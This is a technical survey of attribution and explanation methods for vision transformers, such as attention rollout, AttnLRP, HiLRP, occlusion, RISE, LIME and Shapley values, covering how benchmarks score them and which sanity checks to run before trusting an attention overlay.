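Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If those weights carry relevance of 3, 1 and 0, the scores receive 0.68, 0.02 and 0, a total of 0.70 out of 4. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 3.30 to a hidden constant. They reason that softmax returns equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They count this relevance as preserved, but none of it reaches the image.

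An alternative called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and sends all the relevance through the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that it therefore doesn't need the softmax rule. The map reflects what the class token received, but not why it attended where it did. Suppose the cat lowers the dog score only by drawing the class token's attention away from the dog. CP-LRP can't assign that effect to the cat, while AttnLRP at least has a route for doing so through the attention weights.

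AttnLRP takes little compute because it runs as a modified backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule equals gradient times input, so only the products, normalisation and element-wise functions need changes in the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues also use the γ-rule for vision transformers, where they found much more noise than in language models. AttnLRP is class-specific and can show negative evidence, but its published attention rules cover only standard softmax attention.

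### Windows, shrunken grids and linear attention

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend relevance propagation to designs such as Swin, PVT and EfficientViT. They break these networks down into four kinds of operation and give each a rule:

| Operation | Examples | What happens to the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| linear map | projections, merging patches, shrinking the grid of keys and values | each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution |
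| product of two changing quantities | attention weights times values | one factor counts as fixed, the other gets everything |
| normalisation or gating | softmax, layer normalisation, the division in linear attention | the divisor counts as fixed |
| rearrangement | cutting the grid into windows, shifting the windows | relevance moves with the token |

Swin's windows need no special rule because they only rearrange tokens. When Swin merges four neighbouring patches, it joins their vectors and applies a linear map, so the rule for linear maps splits the relevance among them. PVT reduces the number of keys and values with a strided convolution, which is also linear. If the patches it combines overlap, each patch receives a share of the relevance from every output it contributed to. Linear attention consists of products and a division.

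A careless extension fails because of the division. For example, the fraction a₁ / (a₁ + a₂) equals 0.75 when a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to zero instead of 0.75. The same happens with any operation whose output stays the same when all its inputs are multiplied by the same factor. Treating the divisor as a fixed 4 gives 0.75 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, which add up to the correct total.

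Nishankar and colleagues measured the problem by adding up the relevance that reached the image and dividing it by the class score, so that 1 is exact conservation:

| Model | AttnLRP without the added rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The maps that summed to zero still usually had their brightest point on the object, so nobody would notice the failure by looking at them. HiLRP is better but far from exact. Its conservation proof covers tokens, but the γ-rule in the first layers loses much of the total on the way to the pixels. A HiLRP map of the cat and dog on EfficientViT-B1 might account for less than 1 of the dog score's 6 points.

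HiLRP uses CP-LRP for attention because it kept 0.82 of the relevance in a comparison, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. Part of that gap comes from a difference in counting, since Achtibat and colleagues include the relevance that the hidden constant absorbs. HiLRP's theory doesn't determine the strength of the γ-rule, which changes how the maps look on every model and whether they conserve relevance on EfficientViT-B2. The four operations don't cover MobileViT-v2 because it normalises over the whole image at once.

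*HiLRP* can explain any single number that the model computes. For CLIP, that number can be the similarity between the photograph and a caption, so "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" can give two different maps. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) handles new model designs differently, with a method called DynamicLRP. It defines rules for basic tensor operations instead of whole modules, so one set of rules covers every module built from those operations.

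### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. They need no access to the inside of the model, and one set of forward passes gives maps for all 1,000 classes, because each pass returns a score for every class. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each class.

Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and maps the drop in the class score. In the example, hiding the cat raises the dog score from 6 to 8, which a signed map can show as evidence against "dog". If the dog's face and body each make up half of the dog, hiding either one lowers the score by only 2, but hiding both lowers it by 8. Occlusion therefore undervalues redundant parts, just as removing heads one at a time does. Testing every patch of a ViT-B/16 separately takes 196 forward passes plus one for the original image, and overlapping squares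 take more.

RISE shows the model thousands of images with random parts hidden. A pixel's value is the average score over the images in which it was visible:

M = (1 / (N × E[mask])) Σ_i F_c(x × mask_i) × mask_i

If each region of the example is visible half the time, the dog's face and body get 6 each, the lawn gets 4 and the cat gets 3. The lawn's value isn't zero even though the lawn has no effect on the score, so readers have to compare values with the background. After min-max scaling, the dog is bright, the lawn is dim and the cat is black.

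LIME also hides random parts of the image, usually patches of similar colour called superpixels. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which superpixels are visible, and the fitted coefficients form the map. If every combination of visible superpixels counts equally, the face and the body get 4 each and the cat gets −2. LIME usually gives more weight to images that resemble the original, which moves the coefficients for the face and the body towards 2. The map therefore depends on how LIME measures resemblance.

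Shapley values come from game theory. They average the amount that a region adds over every order in which one could reveal the regions:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other regions, n is the number of regions, and v(S) is the score when only S is visible. The dog's face adds 6 if it appears before the body and 2 if it appears after, so its value is the average, 4. The body also gets 4 and the cat gets −2, so the three values sum to 6. With 196 patches there are 2¹⁹⁶ sets, about 10⁵⁹, so researchers use larger regions and sample random orders of them. Nishankar and colleagues used 64 orders when they checked HiLRP this way. For 50 regions, 64 orders would take about 3,200 forward passes.

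Sarpong and Commey point out that the choice of v often matters more than any other choice in such a method. Two options are to fill the hidden regions with a reference colour or to average the score over realistic images that share the visible regions. If only the dog's face is hidden, most of those realistic images would have a dog's face there, so the dog score would hardly drop, whereas painting the face grey lowers it by 2. The two options always agree only if the regions are independent of one another, which is almost never true of photographs.

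Measured running times vary even more than the number of passes suggests. On average across the models in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients 0.48 seconds, RISE 0.67 seconds, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and saliency took 32, even though SmoothGrad computes more gradients, so small differences probably come from the software.

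### Learned and searched masks

Some methods look for a small part of the image that is enough to produce the model's answer. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *VISION DIFFMASK*, train small networks that read the hidden states of every layer and predict a mask value z_i between 0 and 1 for each patch. The masked image is

x̂_i = z_i × x_i + (1 − z_i) × b

The method replaces hidden patches with the vector b, learned during training, because the model would treat black patches as information. The masks are trained to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the predicted probabilities close to the originals.

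The mask has to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, so a map of the example would probably keep both the cat and the dog, and couldn't separate them as a class-specific method would. Training is slow (25 passes through CIFAR-10 in one experiment) and is necessary for every new model, but each map afterwards takes about one forward pass. The smallest sufficient mask may not be unique. Nalmpantis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that counts red patches in a 3 by 3 grid, which can get the answer from either the red patches or all the others.

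Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for a mask separately for each image, without training. They divide the image into regions and look for a set S that keeps the chosen class's probability high on its own. They can also require that the probability falls when S is hidden:

sufficiency = f(only S visible)

necessity = 1 − f(everything except S visible)

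In the example, the best two regions for "dog" are the face and the body, and the search leaves out the cat because including the cat lowers the score. A greedy search adds the region that raises the score most at each step. With 64 regions, that takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes, and it can miss regions that raise the score only in combination. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, tries random masks of a fixed size, keeps the best ones and samples more like them. The compute it needs depends on the number of masks it tries, not on the number of regions. Since the search maximises the model's response to masked images, it has an advantage in tests that score maps by masking images.

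### The families side by side

In the table, a gradient pass means one forward and one backward pass.

| Family | What it measures | Class-specific | Architectures | Cost per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw attention, rollout | how tokens divide their attention | no | explicit attention tables, usually with a class token | 1 forward pass |
| saliency, SmoothGrad | effect of tiny pixel changes | yes, but often weakly in practice | any differentiable model | 1 gradient pass, or 1 per noisy copy |
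| integrated gradients | each pixel's share of the difference from a reference image | yes, but often weakly in practice | any differentiable model | 1 gradient pass per step, often dozens |
| Grad-CAM | features of one layer, weighted by their average gradient | yes | a spatial grid that receives a gradient; unreliable with linear attention | 1 gradient pass |
| Chefer and colleagues, attention-guided CAM | attention that raises the class score | yes | explicit softmax attention | 1 gradient pass, plus a relevance pass for the full Chefer method |
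| AttnLRP | the score, shared out backwards | yes, with negative evidence | standard softmax attention | about 1 gradient pass |
| HiLRP | the score, shared out backwards | yes, with negative evidence | also windowed, reduced and linear attention | 1 gradient pass |
| occlusion, RISE, LIME | change in the output when parts are hidden | yes, all classes at once | any model | hundreds to thousands of forward passes |
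| Shapley values | average contribution over all orders of revealing regions | yes, all classes at once | any model | sampled orders × regions |
| learned masks | a small set of patches that preserves the prediction | no | vision transformers with accessible hidden states | about 1 forward pass, after training |
| searched masks | a small set of regions that supports one class | yes | any model | 2,080 forward passes for a greedy search of 64 regions |

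## How attention maps score against other methods

Unlike plain attention maps, methods that start from a class score can produce different maps for a dog and a cat in the same image, but those maps don't necessarily match the model's behaviour better. Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so researchers compare methods with indirect tests, and a method that scores best on one test often doesn't on another.

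### What the tests measure

Deletion tests cover the patches one after another, starting with the brightest in the map, and record the probability of the predicted class at every step. Suppose the picture of the dog on the lawn has four patches. Hiding either the face or the body lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6, hiding both lowers it to 0.1, and hiding grass has no effect. A map that ranks the face and body above the grass gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.36. A map that ranks the grass first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.68. Papers usually call this average the area under the curve, and a lower value is better.

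Insertion tests start from an empty image and restore the patches in the same order, so a higher score is better. Some researchers also delete the dimmest patches first and subtract the brightest-first average from that result. The good map in the example scores 0.68 − 0.36 = 0.32. All these tests use only the order of the patches, so a map with one sharp peak and an almost flat map get the same result if they rank the patches alike.

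The Pointing Game and its energy-based version measure localisation, not faithfulness. The Pointing Game score is the share of images where the brightest pixel of the map falls inside a box around the object. The energy-based score is the share of the map's total that lies within the object's exact outline. In the 2 by 2 example from the drawing steps, the class token gives the four patches a total of 0.80, of which 0.44 and 0.08 go to the two patches on the right, where the dog is. The energy score is therefore 0.52 / 0.80 = 0.65. Min-max scaling raises the same map's score to 0.75, so every method in a comparison has to use the same scaling.

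Max-Sensitivity measures how stable a map is. It changes the image slightly a few times, recomputes the map each time, and reports the largest change in the map, so lower scores are better.

Faithfulness correlation covers a random set of pixels, records how far the class score falls, and adds up the map's values over those pixels. It repeats this for many sets, then calculates the correlation between the falls and the sums. A correlation of 1 would mean that the map predicts the falls perfectly.

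### Thirteen methods on eight models

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark that runs all of these tests except the usual forms of deletion and insertion. It covers 13 attribution methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven transformers, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each map explains the class that the model predicted. The table gives the main results for ViT-B/16.

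| Method | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Share inside exact outline (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.677 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.699 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.926 |
| occlusion | 0.76 | – | 0.995 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.413 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.186 |
| saliency | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.692 |
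| attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.090 |
| random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.176 |

Rollout's brightest point is hardly more likely than a random point to fall inside the object's box. Rollout and AttnLRP are undefined on the other six transformers, so the benchmark's significance tests, which require scores on all eight models, exclude both methods.

This gap in coverage can distort comparisons between models. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a plain vision transformer and Grad-CAM to Swin. If one model's maps look better there, the reason could be the model or the explanation method.

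The benchmark's processing may also disadvantage some methods. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map before scoring it. AttnLRP can give a patch a negative value to mark it as evidence against the class, and a strongly negative patch may become the brightest one after this step. A map that correctly shows a cat lowering the dog score could then count as a miss.

### Why a flat map can win on stability

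Rollout has by far the best Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16, ahead of RISE. These two methods also have the flattest maps. On a concentration scale where 0 means every pixel has the same value, rollout scores 0.126 and RISE 0.023, compared with 0.692 for AttnLRP. Because rollout blurs attention across heads and layers, a small change in a few weights mostly averages out before it reaches the map.

A fixed white blob in the middle of a black square would get a perfect Max-Sensitivity score of 0, because it never changes. A low score is good only if the map does respond when something relevant changes, which Max-Sensitivity doesn't measure.

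The ranking of the methods below rollout is also less certain than it looks from the scores. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on 100 images with their own minimal code, its average Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94, a difference they attribute to the software and the exact layer. With the new number, Grad-CAM would be more stable than AttnLRP, not less. Grad-CAM++ remained very unstable. Its median was about 2, but a few extreme values, the highest of them 523, raised its average to 18.

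### Large objects in the middle of the picture

The boxes in the benchmark cover 59% of the image on average and tend to be central, so a method can score well in the Pointing Game by highlighting the middle of the image. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues tested a fixed central blob that doesn't depend on the image or the model. It scored at or near the maximum in the Pointing Game and beat every real method on two other localisation measures, average precision and overlap with the object.

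The test is much harder when maps are scored against exact object outlines. A uniform map puts 18% of its total on the object, and no method in the benchmark exceeded 60%. Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score on Swin fell from perfect to 0.51. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, but Grad-CAM stayed ahead on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues calculated these scores only for gradient and CAM methods, so the benchmark doesn't show how rollout or AttnLRP would do.

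Object size clearly matters in chest X-rays, where the target may be small and far from the centre. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM's brightest point with outlines of 520 findings. The point fell inside the outline for 38% of findings on a ViT-B/16 and 58% on a convolutional network. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline 89% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 93% on ImageNet-S with the same ViT design, and that score alone might suggest that it locates targets as well as a person does.

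*HiLRP* doesn't independently confirm the benchmark, because all four of its authors also wrote the benchmark, and 11 of the 13 methods have identical Pointing Game scores in both papers on the models they share. One of the two exceptions is AttnLRP, which scored 0.78 on ViT-B in *HiLRP* and 0.83 in the benchmark. The benchmark reports using 1,000 images, but *HiLRP* reports using 100 for the full grid of methods and models. With 100 images, the sampling error on rollout's score of 0.64 is about 5 percentage points, which is more than rollout's lead over a random point. With 1,000 images, the error is about 1.5 points. *HiLRP* adds a result for DeiT-B, on which rollout scored only 0.48.

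### Tests that random maps can pass

Faithfulness correlation could not distinguish good maps from bad ones in the benchmark. Its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all methods and models, and the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.57). Scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23.

Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets of pixels per image, and the correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers also has a standard deviation of about 0.23 (1/√19). The scores for single images therefore look like what one would get if the maps had nothing to do with the model. A likely reason is that each set contains only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, fewer than one patch holds, and covering so few scattered pixels barely changes the output. Larger sets or more of them might work better, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge.

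Deletion tests have the opposite problem, because they can damage the image so much that any order of deletion looks good. Wu and colleagues gave each pixel a random score and treated the result as an explanation. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by the random map, last-layer attention or Chefer and colleagues' method. Across three datasets, random maps matched some established methods and beat others on the usual deletion scores. A random map scatters the missing pixels over the whole picture, so it probably damages every patch early on.

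The order of deletion can also reverse a method's ranking. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, integrated gradients did best when the brightest pixels were deleted first and worst when the dimmest were deleted first.

### Whether brighter areas have more influence

Wu and colleagues proposed a test called the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), which also takes the map's values into account. It divides the pixels into ten equal groups from brightest to dimmest and covers one group at a time, leaving the rest of the image intact. It then compares every pair of groups. If the brighter group affects the model's confidence at least as much as the dimmer one, the test adds the difference in their brightness to a total, and otherwise it subtracts the difference. The coefficient is this total divided by the sum of all the differences.

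Suppose the map's totals for three groups are 6, 3 and 1, and covering the groups lowers the confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Covering the brightest group lowers the confidence more than covering either of the others, so those two pairs add the differences between their totals, 6 − 3 = 3 and 6 − 1 = 5. Covering the middle group lowers it less than covering the dimmest, which contradicts the map, so that pair subtracts 3 − 1 = 2. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. A random map averages 0, because its pairs are in the right order half the time.

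On ImageNet, averaged over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, attention scored as follows:

| Attention weights used | Without gradients | With gradients for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| all layers combined | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The top right and bottom left cells show that gradients help more than combining layers. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.39, integrated gradients 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. So plain attention isn't the worst option, but no method scores close to 1.

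SaCo scores also depend on the number of pixel groups. With 5 groups, last-layer attention scored 0.320 and ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, scored 0.318. With 20 groups, last-layer attention fell to 0.14 while ATTCAT rose to 0.36. Rollout scored higher than last-layer attention at every setting. SaCo also creates unnatural images by replacing pixels with the image's average colour, although the problem is milder because it covers only a tenth of the pixels at a time.

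### Medical images

Medical studies are useful because doctors can mark the relevant area and because the images are very different from ImageNet's. Their results also depend on which test is used.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares seven explanation methods on a classifier that labels breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier processes each slice with a DINOv3 encoder and combines the slices with a second transformer. It classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so the methods were compared on a mediocre model.

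Poolpol and colleagues ran the same deletion test with different ways of removing a patch. With black squares, the random order scored 0.355 and the real methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test didn't separate them from random. When they blocked attention to the patches instead, the random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and gradient rollout both scored 0.336. Gradient rollout is rollout with each layer's attention multiplied by gradients for the chosen class.

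Last-layer attention scored 0.407 in this version of the test and rollout scored 0.413, where lower is better. Both clearly beat a random order but trailed the two best methods, partly because they don't take the class into account. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, gradient rollout worsened to 0.409 and Grad-CAM to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention. Averaging is a crude way to remove class information, as they concede, so it may harm Grad-CAM for other reasons.

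Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, tested how well the maps locate disease. They trained ViT-B/16 classifiers to detect bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities. For each task they used four starting points: random weights, or weights pretrained with ImageNet labels, DINO or MAE. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images per task. Chung and colleagues scored the class token's last-layer attention, Grad-CAM and Chefer and colleagues' method with the Pointing Game. They also drew a box around the brightest 5% of each map and measured its overlap with the experts' box.

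Attention beat Grad-CAM in the Pointing Game for 14 of the 16 models. It beat Chefer and colleagues' method for 10, lost for 4 and tied for 2. But Chefer and colleagues' method had the higher overlap for all 12 pretrained models. Last-layer attention is therefore fairly good at finding one point in the diseased area and worse at showing the area's extent.

The model's pretraining sometimes mattered more than the method. On polyps, last-layer attention hit the box for 36% of images after pretraining with labels and for 96% after MAE, although both classifiers were more than 99% accurate. On breast tumours, no method's overlap exceeded 0.08. With only 50 images per task, a difference of 5 or 10 points could easily be chance. Chung and colleagues point out that large boxes inflate the scores for bones and the oesophagus.

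*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient rollout on 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images, using deletion and insertion scores for ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin. Grad-CAM won 10 of the 16 comparisons, gradient rollout won 5, and one was a tie, although the paper concludes that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms gradient rollout. For blood cells, gradient rollout had better (lower) deletion scores on ViT (0.42 against 0.60) and Swin (0.60 against 0.82). DINO with Grad-CAM did best overall, with a deletion score of 0.27 and an insertion score of 0.75 on blood cells.

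### Where researchers scored last-layer attention by itself

Many overlays show the class token's attention in the last layer, but many comparisons include only rollout. When a paper lists "raw attention", the label can mean different things. Chefer and colleagues use the last layer's class-token row, Leem and Seo add up the attention of all layers, and *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) uses the first layer, on the grounds that it is more faithful than deeper ones. A "raw attention" score from one of these papers therefore can't be assumed to apply to the overlay in another.

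*LeGrad* (2024) describes its raw attention baseline as the map from the final layer. It reports deletion scores for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and calls the baseline competitive. The table lists these scores beside the others for last-layer attention. The values for Chung and colleagues are averages over their 16 models.

| Study and test | Better if | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Grad-CAM | Attention with class gradients |
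|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, SaCo | higher | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.38 (last layer), 0.46 (all layers) |
| *LeGrad*, brightest deleted first | lower | 24.0 | 20.1 | 26.9 | – |
| *LeGrad*, dimmest deleted first | higher | 45.6 | 53.1 | 43.2 | – |
| Poolpol and colleagues, deletion | lower | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.336 | 0.336 (gradient rollout) |
| Poolpol and colleagues, insertion | higher | 0.562 | 0.565 | 0.637 | 0.621 (gradient rollout) |
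| Chung and colleagues, Pointing Game | higher | 0.69 | – | 0.47 | 0.64 (Chefer) |
| Chung and colleagues, box overlap | higher | 0.36 | – | 0.27 | 0.39 (Chefer) |

Rollout scores clearly higher than last-layer attention in two of the studies and ties with it on breast MRI. That is a reason to prefer rollout for finding which patches affect the output, but the advantage is small and could disappear on a different model.

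### Results that survive a change of test

Adding gradients for the chosen class usually improves attention maps in tests that remove parts of the image. This holds for Wu and colleagues' coefficient, for the breast MRI scans and in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which deletes the 196 patches one at a time in both orders and takes the difference. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and Leem and Seo's gradient-guided method scored 0.37. The gap was much wider on two-class versions of PASCAL VOC and COCO, where rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18 and the gradient-guided method scored 0.43 and 0.41. We would expect this if rollout's main weakness is that it gives the same map for every class.

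The improvement is less reliable in other tests. Last-layer attention did better than Chefer and colleagues' method in most of Chung and colleagues' Pointing Game results. Nalmpantis and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 while removing patches. When they removed the brightest patches first, where lower accuracy is better, accuracy averaged 9.8% for Chefer and colleagues' method and 18.8% for rollout. When they removed the dimmest first, where higher accuracy is better, rollout was slightly ahead, at 17.8% against 17.1%.

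Nalmpantis and colleagues also tried the methods on their patch-counting model, for which a faithful map marks either the red patches or all the others. Rollout, Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues each failed to do this on some grids. Nalmpantis and colleagues judged this from pictures and gave no failure rate.

Ayyar and colleagues also found rollout more stable than AttnLRP and Grad-CAM, using a different stability measure on photographs of Mexican buildings. Rollout scored 2.3, AttnLRP 6.1 and Grad-CAM 6.2, where lower is better. Despite this, rollout's maps correlated only about as well with where people looked (0.41) as those of AttnLRP (0.42) and Grad-CAM (0.39). Rollout's poor localisation in the benchmark may therefore depend partly on the Pointing Game, which uses only the brightest pixel.

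Ayyar and colleagues also tested a central blob, using a deletion test that compares removing the highest-scored parts of the image first with removing the lowest-scored parts first. On ImageNet, the blob scored 1.26, a random map 0.02 and AttnLRP 8.69. Unlike in the Pointing Game, a map gains little on this test by favouring the centre.

Whether Grad-CAM scores better than attention varies between studies. Grad-CAM easily beats attention in the 2026 benchmark and on breast MRI, but loses to last-layer attention in Wu and colleagues' study, in *LeGrad*, and in most of Chung and colleagues' results. On the Mexican buildings, rollout beat Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.345 against 0.414) and insertion (0.848 against 0.820).

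One likely reason is that "Grad-CAM" refers to two different calculations. The benchmark applies it to patch tokens, while Chefer et al., Wu et al., Chung et al. and Ayyar et al. apply it to the last layer's attention weights. In the Wu, Chung and Ayyar studies, Grad-CAM did worse than a plain attention map on most measures. None of these studies ran both versions on the same model and images, so differences in data and tests could also contribute. A paper that reports better results than Grad-CAM on a vision transformer may have compared against only the weaker, attention-weight version.

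## Checks to run before relying on an overlay

Benchmark scores are averages over many photographs, so they can't show whether a particular overlay is reliable. Six checks help assess a single overlay. The first two reuse the weights behind the overlay, and the third and fourth take about one extra pass through the network each. The fifth needs a second copy of the model, and the sixth takes a few dozen passes. Each check rules out a different misreading, so an overlay that fails one may still support a narrower claim.

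### Check 1: uniform weights and a central blob

Dividing a head's lowest and highest weights by the uniform weight shows how unevenly it spreads its attention. If the results are 0.8 and 1.3, the attention is almost even, and the contrast in the picture comes from the scaling. The overlay then shows only that this head has no clear preference in this photograph.

The next check compares the overlay with a blob that is brightest at the centre of the grid and fades towards the edges, by measuring how much of each one's total weight falls on the object. If the object covers 30 of the 196 patches, a uniform map would put about 15% of its weight there. If the blob puts 40% there and the overlay 43%, the overlay is hardly better than a map that doesn't depend on the photograph. A photograph with its subject near a corner makes a better test. Walmer and colleagues found that the class-token maps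 of models like DINO and MoCo-v3 tend to be centred blobs, so this comparison matters most for those models. For label-trained classifiers and CLIP, a plot of the token norms is often more useful.

### Check 2: every head in the layer

One check is to draw the maps of all heads side by side on the same scale. The check fails if the overlay's pattern appears in only one or two of the twelve panels. The caption can then describe those heads but not the whole model, because the best-looking of many maps may show a pattern by chance.

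ViT-Explainer, the learning tool by Hernandez and colleagues, lets users step through 16 heads in each of 24 layers, which gives a quick impression of how much heads differ. It divides the photograph into only 3 by 3 patches, so each head's table has 100 entries. Hernandez and colleagues point out that attention may behave differently on a normal grid, so the check itself has to use the same model and grid as the overlay.

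### Check 3: a shifted or mirrored image

One check compares the maps from two crops of the same photograph, with the second crop starting 32 pixels further to the right. With 16-pixel patches, everything in the shared area moves exactly two columns to the left and each patch there still holds the same pixels, so the 12 shared columns can be lined up and compared. A shift of 5 pixels would change the contents of every patch and make any difference harder to interpret.

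If the bright area stays in the same cells while the dog moves, the head is attending by position, and the overlay is not evidence that the model detected the dog. *AttentionViz* (2023), which presents a tool for viewing the queries and keys of many images at once, reports this behaviour in layers 3 and 4 of a model with 32-pixel patches, where tokens attended to all the patches in their own row or column.

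The maps for the original and shifted images don't have to agree perfectly. When Nishankar and colleagues shifted images on Swin by whole windows, their HiLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for plain gradient maps. Mirroring the image is simpler than shifting it, but it tests very little if the subject is in the middle.

An overlay may highlight a brown dog because of its colour rather than because it is a dog. AttentionViz reports one head that matched patches by colour and another that matched them by brightness. Converting the photograph to grey, or using one of a brown dog in front of a brown wall, would reveal a head that matches by colour.

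### Check 4: a different class

Comparing the maps for the model's first and second choices of class shows whether an overlay is class-specific. Raw attention and rollout fail this check without any computation, because they give the same map for every class. Their overlays can still show where the class token gathered information, but they can't support the claim that the model chose "dog" over "wolf" because of the face. If a gradient or relevance method gives nearly identical maps for the two classes, it isn't class-specific in practice, even if its formula depends on the class.

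For a model that matches images with text, the equivalent check is to change the caption. For a photograph of a koala, Nishankar and colleagues measured a CLIP similarity of 0.33 with a matching caption and 0.20 with an unrelated one. The HiLRP map for the matching caption showed more positive relevance on the animal, but they judged this from only a few pictures, each with a single clear subject.

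### Check 5: random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map can only help debug a model if it depends on what the model learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a lot. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back to the image, gave almost the same map even when the whole network was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no model.

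The experiment also showed that judging maps by eye can easily mislead. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the rank correlation with the original signed map had dropped to about zero almost at once.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

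None of these networks was a transformer, and attention maps need a slightly different procedure. Resetting the classification head can't change the maps, because the network computes them before it reaches the head. The randomisation should therefore start with the query and key matrices of the layer in the overlay. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), a randomly initialised model attends uniformly over all tokens, so a trained map with clear peaks should look clearly different from the randomised one. If the two overlays look alike, the likely causes are min-max scaling and the photograph under the mask.

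The comparison needs a suitable measure. Cosine similarity, a common choice, is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. The four patch weights from the drawing example, 0.08, 0.44, 0.20 and 0.08, have a cosine similarity of 0.81 with a completely flat map. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces a small transformer for medical images, compares maps before and after randomising all its weights, using 28 images per method:

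| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the brightest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| rollout with class gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Two unrelated maps would share about 10% of their brightest patches. For rollout with class gradients, the other two columns show that the order of the patches changed almost completely, although cosine similarity alone would suggest that the map doesn't depend on the weights at all. Plain rollout kept about a quarter of its brightest patches, so a little of its pattern may come from the architecture or the image.

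Other tests on transformers had similar results. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention layers of a small DeiT destroyed the maps, and Jeanneret and colleagues saw large changes in the maps of their Hindered Transformer. Randomising only part of a model can be misleading. When *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) combined a trained convolutional network with an untrained transformer, the maps were very noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects.

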